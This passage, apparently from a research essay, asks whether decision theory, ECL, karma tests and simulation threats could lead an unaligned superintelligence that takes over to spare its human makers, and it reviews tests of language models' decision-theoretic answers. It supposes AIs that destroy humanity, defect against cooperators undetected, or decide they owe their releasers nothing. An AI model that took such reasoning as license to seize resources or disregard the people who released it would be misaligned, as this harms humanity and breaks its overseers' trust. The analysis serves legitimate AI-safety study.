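Here p_w is the chance that the agent is the weaker party in an encounter, and p_s is the chance that it is the stronger. The agent gains g if a stronger party spares it and loses c if it spares a weaker one, and d is how much its own decision to spare raises the chance that a stronger party spares it.

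Oesterheld's figures suggest a value for d. He supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us, and that our cooperating makes each of the remaining 0.01% one percentage point more likely to cooperate. Our cooperating then raises the chance that a randomly chosen stronger party will be merciful by 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Suppose an AI cares above all about surviving, and thinks it has a 10% chance of being the weaker party and a 90% chance of being the stronger. Survival is worth 1 to it, and it would lose a billionth of that by leaving a civilisation its planet. If d is one in a million, the left side of the inequality is 0.1 × 10^-6 × 1, or 10^-7, and the right side is 0.9 × 10^-9. The expected gain is about 111 times the expected loss, so this AI could spare a hundred civilisations and still expect a net gain. Sparing even one would be a net loss only if d fell below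 nine in a billion.

A paperclip maximiser gains one planet's worth of paperclips if a stronger party leaves it a planet, and gives up the same amount if it leaves a planet to someone else. So g equals c, the two cancel, and the condition becomes p_w × d > p_s. With the same odds, d would have to be greater than 9, but d is a difference between two probabilities and cannot be more than 1. The maximiser therefore won't leave a planet to a weaker party, even if every stronger party is an exact copy of it.

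More favourable odds would not help a maximiser much. If it were equally likely to be the weaker or the stronger party, it would only break even, and only if the correlation were perfect. The trade between the paperclip AI and the staple AI worked because each had planets that suited the other's purpose better than its own. Sparing offers a maximiser no such gain, since a planet that a stronger party leaves it yields no more paperclips than one it takes from a weaker party. The argument therefore applies mainly to AIs whose goals can be satisfied with limited resources, or that value their own survival far more than a little extra territory.

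### A shared decision theory is not goodwill

Soares has a parable for people who still expect LDT agents to be kind to one another. A being called Omicron puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another. Omicron tells an LDT agent that it may take either box or both, and that Omicron has already decided whether to fill the first. The agent takes both because Omicron, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, did not try to predict the choice, so leaving the second box would waste $1,000. A CDT agent looking on is astonished because it mistakenly thought that LDT agents always take one box.

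Oesterheld also separates reasoning from values. He imagines 20 sadists who play a donation game in which the prizes are hours spent torturing a slave. They all make decisions in a similar way, so each should cooperate. This leads to more torture than if they had all defected, because superrational cooperation offers nothing to anyone outside the group.

A superintelligence could thus follow LDT flawlessly and still destroy humanity. This does not refute the argument from shared reasoning, which depends on a link between the AI's choices and those of minds at least as capable as it is. The argument does not assume that the AI has goodwill. Nor does it require humans to be able to read an AI's mind, and Soares's main objection to bargaining with an AI was that they can't.

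### How similar the reasoners must be

Oesterheld considers two agents who can each either help the other or keep a smaller benefit for themselves, and works out how closely their choices must be linked for helping to be worthwhile. Helping is worthwhile if the benefit to the other agent exceeds what the helper gives up divided by d. Here d is how much more likely one agent is to help if the other helps than if it doesn't. If the two always choose alike, d is 1, and the help only has to be worth more than what the helper gives up. If each is 80% likely to match the other, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the help must be worth more than five thirds of what the helper gives up. At 51%, d is 0.02, and the help must be worth more than 50 times what the helper gives up.

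An EDT agent that knows little about other civilisations can have a surprisingly large d. Suppose an AI thinks the proportion of powerful civilisations that are merciful to weak ones is equally likely to be anything from none to all. If it regards itself as a typical case, its own choice is its first evidence about that proportion. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next civilisation is merciful is then two thirds if the AI is merciful and one third if it is not, so d is a third. If the AI had already seen 20 other civilisations choose, d would be only 1/23.

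This calculation overstates the case for mercy if the AI knows why it is being merciful. Oesterheld points out that doing something only for a particular reason reveals nothing about agents who do not care about that reason. An AI that spares the weak because of superrationality therefore learns only about other superrational agents. The condition is stricter for an LDT agent, which needs the stronger party to be running or predicting something like its own decision procedure.

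Oesterheld considers whether a stronger party might be inclined to do the opposite of what the agent does, and thinks it unlikely, partly for a mathematical reason. Any number of agents can make the same choice, but three or more cannot all do the opposite of one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C agree. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the average covariance between pairs of agents, a measure of how far their choices move together, can be as high as a quarter, but among a million agents it cannot fall below about minus one in four million.

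It must also be clear what counts as "the same decision" when the parties are in very different positions. One may be deciding how to treat a planet of farmers, and another how to treat a rival superintelligence. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to the subject, treats the link as holding between particular decisions rather than between agents, so two minds might match on one question but not on another. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, suggests that broad resolutions are easier to match than specific acts. If someone resolves to be more inclined to help other value systems, the corresponding resolution for anyone else is fairly clear. "Spare those weaker than yourself" is similarly broad, which counts in its favour.

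The ECL in that title stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the current name for Oesterheld's proposal that similar reasoners across a vast universe should each give some weight to the others' goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists work from 2017 to 2025 in its *Overview* of the research but notes that the topic is not currently one of its priorities.

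Oesterheld hoped that the size of the universe would make up for weak correlations. If a billion agents are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate when we do, then when we cooperate we should expect ten million more of them to cooperate too. That matters to an agent with goals for the universe as a whole, but it doesn't help an AI worried about its own survival, because its survival depends on whichever stronger party finds it.

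Even for an agent with universal goals, the large numbers appear on both sides of the account. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sets this out in a model with many agents of several types, each type having its own goals and circumstances. When an agent decides to compromise, this is also evidence that all the others of its type will compromise, and their sacrifices cost its goals far more than its own sacrifice does. Compromise pays for a type only if

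(share of other types × what they contribute) ≥ (share of its own type × what its members give up)

The total number of agents cancels out, so only the mix of their goals matters. An agent that is certain everyone else shares its goals has nobody to trade with.

The gains also shrink faster than the share of agents of other types. In one of Treutlein's examples, agents of two types can spend resources on either type's goals, and the benefit grows with the square root of the amount spent. If an agent thinks that half of the others are of the other type, cooperation raises its expected utility by 41%. The gain falls to about 5% if it thinks a quarter are, and to 0.6% if it thinks a tenth are. The decline is slower when the benefit grows with the logarithm of the amount spent. Treutlein also shows that if the agents' choices are independent, the only equilibria are ordinary ones, in which each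 agent pursues its own goals.

The most serious doubt concerns which agents an AI's choices would be linked to. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. That would greatly weaken the case for mercy. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser's mercy raised the probability of mercy by one percentage point for other paperclip maximisers, but by only one in a million for everyone else. If the two groups were equally common and had the same opportunities, it would have to expect its fellow maximisers to give up 10,000 units for each unit it could expect to gain from the mercy of others.

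Oesterheld answers an earlier version of this worry by arguing that a decision theory is compatible with a huge range of goals, so agents with very different goals could use the same one. That seems right, but it only shows that some correlation across values is possible. For an AI that prizes survival, d only has to exceed nine in a billion on the figures above. For an AI whose goals take in the whole universe, whether it has reason to spare the weak could easily depend on how the two correlations compare, and nobody has a good way of estimating either.

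### A pact among superintelligences

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander (2018) goes much further, though half in jest, and ends by deriving something very like God. He published the essay on April Fools' Day, which fell during Passover that year.

Suppose two AIs, one that makes paperclips and one that makes thumbtacks, are about to fight over a galaxy, and both know that the paperclip maker has a 60% chance of winning. They could avoid the war by merging into a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander imagines superintelligences in separate universes reaching a similar agreement by predicting one another, until all of them pursue a blend of everyone's values. But if the blend reflected each party's strength, the values of a civilisation with no chance of winning a war would get almost no weight.

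Alexander argues for better terms for the weak using a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he gives a million dollars to anyone who he predicts would have paid him $5 had it landed heads. If it lands heads, he asks for the $5. Paying at that point only loses $5, but an updateless agent pays anyway, because being the type of person who pays was worth an expected $499,997.50 before the toss.

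A poor man could make a similar appeal to a rich one by saying, "I would help you if our positions were reversed and I predicted that you would have helped me." Alexander suggests that strong superintelligences might likewise give the weak more weight than their power warrants, so that they themselves would have done better if they had been weak. He admits that this leaves out some complications, such as whether the poor man can really predict the rich man's thoughts, and whether he made his resolution before he knew that he was poor. Both complications are more serious for humans appealing to a superintelligence.

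Alexander also assumes that joining the pact is always better than staying out, so every sane superintelligence joins. Treutlein's results give reason to doubt this, because a compromise among everyone can be unstable if some parties could do better by forming a smaller pact. When each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the others, some stable compromise always exists, provided that any group thinking of leaving expects the worst possible response from the rest. If it expects the rest to go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable compromise. Even a stable compromise only ensures that no group gets less than it could get alone. A civilisation that cannot defend its planet could get nothing alone, so the strong could leave it out and their pact could still be stable.

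### Karma tests

An AI that had conquered its planet and found no rivals might conclude that nobody was stronger. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak*, a post from April 2025, proposes a way to keep such an AI from ever being certain of this. Once humans have a friendly superintelligence, they would simulate worlds and edit the inhabitants' minds so that even mathematics and logic seemed to prove that nobody could be stronger than the inhabitants' rulers.

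In the post's example, the rulers are a cabal of old ladies who have mastered wizardry. Whenever the wizards reason from first principles, the simulators adjust their thoughts so that magic seems mathematically inevitable. Actors replace anyone the wizards decide to torture. After a few years, the simulators bring the wizards out of the simulation. Those who showed the weak some mercy are given control of far more resources in the real world, while the cruel ones become ordinary citizens. The simulators avoid harsh punishments because they might be in a test themselves.

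This is the argument from shared reasoning, with simulators as the stronger party. If humans decide to run such tests, their decision is some evidence that others do too, and that an AI that has proved itself supreme is being tested. The post treats this as only a remote possibility, but suggests it could justify spending a billionth of the universe on kindness. The post puts the number of stars within reach at 10^22, so a billionth would be ten trillion.

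One commenter objected that if humans ran tests to fool a superintelligence, this would be little evidence of how common such tests are, and that a powerful civilisation which had already solved its problems with AI would have no reason to run them. The author replied that any civilisation might have a conflict in which one side feared total defeat, and that side would have the same motive.

Matolcsi, whose own plan also relies on simulations, asked how the AI could know what the testers wanted, since they might be crystal people who care about rocks. The author replied that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since the universe has room for them. Matolcsi accepted that there is room for humans and mosquitoes, but not for everything that could loosely be called an "agent", let alone for agents that do not exist yet. An AI that doubts logic itself also has little basis for guessing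 the testers' values, because it could not assume, for example, that they had evolved or that simple wishes are more likely than complicated ones. He thought such trades were worth attempting eventually but saw a decent chance that they would not work at all.

His question matters most for linear goals. The post suggests that the reward for kindness might be a googolplex times more paperclips, which could outweigh whatever a paperclip maximiser would lose by being kind. But if the maximiser acts on tiny chances of enormous rewards, it must also consider testers who reward ruthlessness or the building of gold obelisks. The promised reward favours mercy only if testers are more likely to want mercy than the alternatives. The shared-reasoning argument gives some support for this, since testers who fear that someone is stronger than they are would have reason to want the strong to be merciful.

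### Reward and punishment by third parties

Soares grants that an AI might also spare the weak because others would otherwise refuse to cooperate with it. Suppose an AI plays a series of one-off prisoner's dilemmas. A player gets 3 points for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Some of the other players are cooperate-rocks, which always cooperate. Others are punishers, who cooperate only with players that would cooperate with both them and the rocks. The rest are ordinary traders, who cooperate with any player that would cooperate with them, regardless of how that player treats rocks.

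| The AI's policy | Against a rock | Against a punisher | Against an ordinary trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit rocks | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In Soares's example, 10% of the players are rocks and the rest are punishers. An AI that spares the rocks gets 2 on average, and one that exploits them gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. With only these two kinds of player, exploiting the rocks yields less than sparing them whenever rocks account for less than half of the stakes.

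Ordinary traders change the threshold at which exploitation does better than mercy. If rocks hold a share r of the stakes and punishers a share q, an AI that exploits rocks averages 2 + r − q, while a merciful AI averages 2. Exploitation therefore does better whenever r is greater than q, even if both shares are small. With 10% rocks, 5% punishers and 85% ordinary traders, it averages 2.05.

Soares believes the punishers' share is actually close to zero. He sees no virtue in cooperating with a rock, and thinks anyone who dislikes being exploited should stop acting like a rock. He also argues that players should be counted by wealth, measured in the paperclips they could provide, rather than by number. People who release an AI on a guess give it control of the universe-shard, and he doubts that all the aliens who might object could together offer it half that much in trade.

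The comparison of wealth counts much less against the argument if humans ask for only one planet. The punishers would then have to withhold trade worth more than a planet, rather than trade worth more than half a universe-shard. They would still have to exist and find out how the AI had treated its makers.

Third parties would also need a reason to punish. In the table, a punisher who meets an exploiter gets 1 when it could have had 2 by cooperating. It might accept that loss because it cares about the weak, or because it fears that someone stronger still would regard it as powerless. The second motive relies on the argument from shared reasoning, so punishers who act on it cannot rescue that argument if it fails for other reasons. Bostrom has speculated about a "cosmic host" of powerful minds with their own norms, and these minds could be the punishers if those norms protected the weak.

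### Whether the weak must share the logic

The link in the second and third steps is between an agent and those above it. It doesn't depend on the weak civilisation's own reasoning, so that civilisation could benefit without having heard of decision theory. Similarly, the last person on the donation ladder gets $5 from a superrational neighbour whether or not they would have given anything themselves.

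But an agent can get the same protection with fewer resources by sparing only some weaker parties. Oesterheld himself recommends helping only those who cooperate superrationally. A superrational agent knows that it meets this condition, so stronger parties that adopt the same rule will still spare it. It is uncertain whether humanity would qualify, since most people have never considered the question and most of Hofstadter's carefully chosen friends defected.

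A superintelligence might go further and limit cooperation to minds that can carry out this reasoning reliably, which would include itself and exclude humans. Oesterheld warns against any restriction tighter than his own. An agent that looks for rules that favour it at the expense of other superrational agents has reason to expect the same from them, and a far greater mind could set a standard that the superintelligence just fails to meet. This warning helps humans only if they count as superrational. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* uses a looser standard, on which one should benefit the values of people whose decisions *might* correlate with one's own. A young civilisation that could still come to reason this way would have a better claim under this standard.

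The resources involved also favour a generous rule. The survival-minded AI in the model gains about 111 times what it gives up to spare one civilisation, and working out which planets deserved mercy might use more resources than destroying the rest would save. But if the AI found a thousand weaker civilisations, on those figures it would give up more by sparing them all than it would gain.

The broadest rule would also apply to people. The *Karma Tests* post includes octopuses and insects among the weaker agents and calls for kindness to unfortunate people, weaker countries and animals. Alexander wonders whether giving to a beggar might convince distant minds that are somehow beggar-like to be friendlier to values like his own, but says he still needs to think this part through.

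## Whether the argument survives once the strong know they are strong

The argument from shared reasoning starts with an agent that may be weaker than somebody else. But an AI might take over its planet, search everything within reach and find no rival. Sparing the weak made sense as protection while the AI could still turn out to be the weaker party. Once it knows that it is the stronger one, leaving the original inhabitants their planet looks like a sacrifice for protection it no longer needs. Trade between different histories has the same problem. An AI that has won would have to give something up in its own history, and what it hoped to get in return would arrive only in a history where it lost.

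### Paying after the fact

Parfit's hitchhiker is in a similar position once she reaches the city. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), she values the risk of dying in the desert at −$1,000,000. If the driver is right 99% of the time about whether she will pay the $1,000, a hitchhiker who would pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, which gives an expected loss of $10,990. One who would keep her money has an expected loss of $990,000. In the city, only the $1,000 is still at stake.

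She does at least owe the driver her life. Someone who pays in a counterfactual mugging, the thought experiment behind Alexander's pact among superintelligences, has received nothing. In the usual version, the predictor asks for $100 if the coin lands tails, and gives $10,000 to those who would have paid if it lands heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

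After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, so followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) refuse. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes this agent's attitude as being "all your copies at once", so that the copy who saw heads still counts.

An AI that talked its makers into releasing it is like the hitchhiker, while one that won by its own strength is like the person who sees tails. It is harder to explain why the second AI should give anything up for others.

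### The case for ignoring what one knows

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that is equivalent to counterfactual mugging but needs no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If the card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, for an average loss of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% every time and she loses 25 cents.

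So an Alice who draws a low card should give up 25 cents to improve how she would have done with a high one. This only requires Bob to understand how she thinks. People seem to follow the same logic when they refuse on principle to answer certain questions, even when the honest answer would do them no harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. They point out that taking one box is equivalent to paying the driver, yet the most common view is that a rational agent takes both boxes, and some people who hold it also think the hitchhiker should pay. They suspect this is because people picture the money left behind in Newcomb's problem, but the death in the desert in the hitchhiker's case.

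They also argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. With opaque boxes and a 99% predictor, a follower of EDT takes one box and expects $990,000. With transparent boxes, she takes both no matter what she sees. The predictor nearly always foresees this, so she expects only $11,000. She would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. By the same reasoning, an AI that followed EDT could have a reason to avoid finding out whether it had won. An updateless agent doesn't need the blindfold, because seeing the boxes doesn't change its policy.

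Both arguments assess a policy from an earlier point of view, and *Embedded Agency* warns that this only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, from July 2026, suggests that paying is easier to accept as a way of cooperating with one's past self. That fits the hitchhiker well, since she was dying in the desert an hour ago. It fits less well for a superintelligence that first thinks about mercy after its victory. No past self of that AI wondered which side it would be on, so the AI would have to honour a bargain that an imaginary, more ignorant version of itself would have made.

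### The case against

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never face such a choice again. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He accepts that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would grant.

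Defenders of FDT reply that its followers do better overall. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom one counts. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT looks better if one also counts the people the blackmailer left alone, but even then it can do worse. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so under FDT he should have children.

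Schwarz adds that an engineer could get most of the benefits of FDT by changing what an agent cares about instead of its decision theory. A follower of CDT with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one who cares about her twin will cooperate with her. This is a good answer for someone designing an AI from scratch, but it doesn't help against an unaligned AI, which by definition did not end up with the concerns its makers wanted.

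The philosopher William MacAskill presents a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn them slowly to death if they take it, while Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated this person, saw the simulation take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. She left a note explaining this, and she makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends Left, because if the person's reasoning led to Left, the simulation would have chosen Left too and there would be no bomb.

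Judged in advance, taking Left saves $100 almost every time and leads to a horrible death once in 10^24 cases. It is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10^26. MacAskill thinks this is the wrong way to judge it. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that a decision problem should come with an account of how people get into it. He argued that the story of the bomb implies things could have gone otherwise, so one may count those possibilities too. Another commenter thought the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, anyone who does see one knows the predictor has made her one mistake, and even updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends Right.

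An AI that has won can see that it has won, just as the last person can see the bomb. It would lose far less by sparing a planet than that person would by burning to death, but Guaranteed Payoffs makes no exception for small losses. If the AI is certain that nobody will ever reward or punish it, then under the principle it should take the planet. MacAskill thinks a similar principle would cover near-certainty. That seems doubtful here, because an agent that is only nearly certain still has to weigh a small chance of a large reward against the value of one planet.

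MacAskill prefers to judge acts and agents separately, both by their causal effects. On this view, paying the driver is the wrong act, though it may be right to be someone who pays. The timing of a commitment therefore matters. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that even an agent following CDT would prefer to choose a policy in advance, to stop its later choices from drifting away from its aims. So an AI that follows CDT might bind itself to mercy while its victory was still in doubt. But it would do so only for the sake of parties its commitment could causally affect, which excludes civilisations beyond the cosmic horizon.

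### Doubts from the inventor of UDT

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, now also doubts that it is on the right track. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists several unsolved problems. One involves indexical values, which refer to the agent's own position, such as wanting *oneself* to survive. UDT assumes that agents have no such values, but humans seem to have them. This is a problem for the argument from shared reasoning, which worked best for an AI that cared above all about its own survival.

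Another problem is that defectors can do better than cooperators when nobody can identify them. In one example, 90% of a population are UDT agents, the rest are CDT agents, and random pairs play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 3 points for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The UDT agents do best to cooperate and average 1.8 points, while the CDT agents defect and average 2.8. A ruthless superintelligence could similarly do better than its merciful peers if they had no way to detect it.

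Dai also mentions commitment races, in which each party hurries to commit before the others do, and the difficulty of being updateless about logic. An agent can ignore how a coin landed by using the odds from before the toss, but it is much less clear how it could ignore something it has worked out by thinking. If an AI proves that humans never had a chance of building an AI that served them, it is hard to say what earlier odds it should use.

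A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* rejected UDT because they cared only about the real world. They thought the usual reason for acting as if one cared about worlds that don't exist is that a rational agent's choices at different times should be consistent, and they saw no independent support for that requirement. Dai found it puzzling that such a person would sometimes want to bind their later self, even though that self would know more about which world was real. The commenter replied that the two selves have different incentives. The hitchhiker in the desert is better off if the driver expects her to pay, but once she reaches the cash machine, she is better off keeping her money.

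That position seems consistent, and an unaligned AI could easily hold it. A paperclip maximiser might count only paperclips that actually exist. Whether this rules out payment depends on what is real. Suppose the predictor tossed a quantum coin and the many-worlds interpretation is correct. The heads branch then exists, and an agent that values money in both branches can pay the $100 because paying is evidence that it gets the reward in the heads branch. Even an agent that follows EDT could pay for this reason. But if humans lose in every branch, paying provides no such evidence, and only an updateless agent would still have a reason to pay.

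### Whether people can bind their successors

The humans who are supposed to reward a merciful AI face the same question, because they would be giving the reward in a history where they had won and were safe. Matolcsi wants people to commit now to giving away planets later, because they might not care enough once the danger is over. He fears that in a million years his future self will decide that ten planets are too many to give for one. He describes the commitment as his current self yelling at his future self to bail people out anyway.

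Dai replied that nothing people do today would bind their successors, just as an adult would ignore a solemn childhood promise to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Another commenter had known a few adults who made such promises to themselves, but agreed that most people would not follow through.

Matolcsi thought the comparison supported his argument. He was asking for something more like one part in a hundred million of the adult's money, and he expected that most people would keep that promise. Dai doubted it. People today get less from each extra dollar, so a rich adult would hardly miss so small a share, but future utilitarians might value each extra star as much as the last. If 10^22 stars are within reach, as the *Karma Tests* post assumes, a hundred-millionth of them is a hundred trillion stars.

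Someone else pointed out that an unaligned AI would not know whether the humans would deliver the reward either. If it gave them even odds, the expected reward would be half as large and might still be enough. This seems right, but a promise that has no effect on the successors gives the AI little reason to assign even odds. The promise has to be evidence of what people like those who made it would later want.

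A more forceful way to bind successors is to build updateless reasoning into the AIs that will control the resources. Dai opposes this even more strongly than relying on UDT personally, because such AIs might never abandon the theory, even if it is wrong. Another commenter advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the scheme later, since acausal trade could be dangerous. Matolcsi worried that people with nothing to lose would think carefully and then refuse. He suggested promising to go ahead unless serious new drawbacks appeared or the pros and cons turned out very different from how they looked in 2024.

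### Which theory each route requires

Much therefore depends on how the winning AI makes decisions. "Yes" in this table means that an agent that follows the theory could have a reason to spare the weak if the reward is large enough and the other conditions hold.

| Reason to spare the weak | CDT | EDT | Updateless LDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators may reward it, and the AI is unsure whether it is in a simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
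| A stronger party that reasons similarly may exist nearby | No | Yes | Yes |
| Such a party might have existed, but the AI knows that it doesn't | No | No | Yes |
| A civilisation in another region or branch will trade | No | Yes, if the AI's goals extend there | Yes, if the AI's goals extend there |
| The AI's makers released it because they could tell it would keep its word | No | No | Yes |

Only the first row works for all three theories, which is why Matolcsi prefers to talk about simulations. He thinks the first AI to take over might well follow something like CDT, as he believes many humans do. A commenter disagreed about humans, citing how they respond to threats.

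CDT might support acausal trade in slightly more cases than the table suggests. It can favour taking one box when the predictor works by simulation, and *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) argues that only an accurate simulation could predict a person's choice almost perfectly. A distant trading partner could influence an AI that follows CDT in the same way by simulating it, as long as the AI cared about what happened outside the simulation. The partner could not do this with rougher methods or abstract proofs.

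An accurate simulation also undermines the premise that a winner knows it has won, because a simulated AI would see the same evidence of victory. A commenter called dxu argued similarly against Schwarz that the person facing the blackmailer might be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real. An AI could be equally sure only if it thought that nobody could simulate it or that nobody wanted to.

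### Imagining a different answer

The last column of the table assumes that an agent can work out what would follow if its reasoning had a different result. For example, a follower of logical decision theory (LDT) who considers defecting against a copy has to imagine a different output from the algorithm they both run. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call the link between such agents subjunctive dependence.

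An algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing that the output is different is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible a counterpossible. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek counts the need for a theory of counterpossibles among the challenges facing FDT.

Schwarz points out that mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and derive a contradiction from it. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. So if FDT in fact recommends taking one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. It is also unclear how much else should change along with the output. MacAskill suspects that the nearest world with different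 arithmetic would have laws of nature so different that it contained no atoms.

He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every number that ours would show without one, and omit it where ours would include it. If the sign means "negative" there, the two calculators compute different things, and if it means "positive", they compute the same thing in different notation, but nothing inside the machines determines which meaning it has.

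Predictions based on statistics raise a further problem. If Scots tended to take one box and the English both, a predictor could do better than chance just by asking where people came from. She would not be running anything like their reasoning, so FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes. Humans might likewise release an AI because others like it have usually behaved well. Their prediction might be fairly accurate, but an AI that followed FDT could still decide that it owed them nothing.

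*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by treating the dependence between agent and predictor as part of the problem's description. That is reasonable for a thought experiment, but nobody can stipulate that a distant alien's decision depends on an AI's reasoning. Demski's defence avoids impossible suppositions in simpler cases. When a single agent faces a known set of chance events, UDT picks the policy that had the highest expected value before any of them happened. This handles counterfactual mugging and the bomb, but not situations with several agents or uncertainty about logic. A bargain between superintelligences involves both.

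### How language models answer

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is best, because "best" can mean many things. If a miracle could override an agent's programming at the moment of choice, CDT would give the best results. If we compare people who actually take one box with people who actually take both, EDT does best. If we ask which programmers build the most successful agents, the answer may be different again. If this is right, nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do by discovering the correct theory, because its behaviour will depend on what its training happened to produce.

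Language models offer some early evidence about that. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues reported that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* tested seven leading models on the same problem in early 2026, and all of them took one box. The six that answered the smoking problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, chose to smoke. Together, those answers look more like LDT than simple EDT.

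The survey was informal, and one follow-up question suggests that some models were repeating a familiar answer. The question reduced the million dollars to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is then worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010, so EDT and LDT favour two boxes. One box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, but Grok calculated the same values as DeepSeek and still took one.

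DTBench, a larger test, has 537 multiple-choice questions on choices that give evidence of what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, 407 of them have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions with correct answers right. The model evidently understands what the theories recommend, but its score doesn't show which theory it would act on.

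Few of these questions test whether a model would still keep its side of a trade once it knew it had won. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, one of the test's makers reviewed the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Ordinary EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all gave the same answer on 13 of them. Ordinary EDT differed from both of the other theories on only two questions.

Models are also less consistent when they play a game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached a point between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

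The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the common good, so their cooperation is poor evidence that they would be kind to anyone who could not affect those payoffs. Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A superintelligence deciding whether its choice is linked to an alien's would need better evidence than these scores.

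Training can also change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The training procedure sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Two cooperators earned 1 point each and two defectors earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. When eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a defector averages about 1.07 points and a cooperator about −0.07, so training reinforces defection even though the average score would be higher if all 16 cooperated.

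After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. By contrast, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT all 100 times they were asked which theory was correct. The experiment used an artificial set-up designed to make the effect easy to see, and nobody knows how strong the effect would be in ordinary training. Developers could also deliberately train a model in the opposite direction, and a model that later became a superintelligence might revise its views again.

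## Simulations that reward an AI for sparing its makers

Rewards from simulators could sway an AI whichever of the three decision theories it follows. Rolf Nelson proposed an early plan of this kind in 2007, and Matolcsi's is the most detailed.

### Nelson's promise

Nelson imagined one future in which people build a friendly AI and another in which they build a rogue AI, perhaps in 2040. He promised that in the first future, the friendly AI would run a copy of the rogue AI in a simulation and switch the copy off if it destroyed the simulated humans. A rogue AI that had just taken over could not tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it would have a reason to leave people alone.

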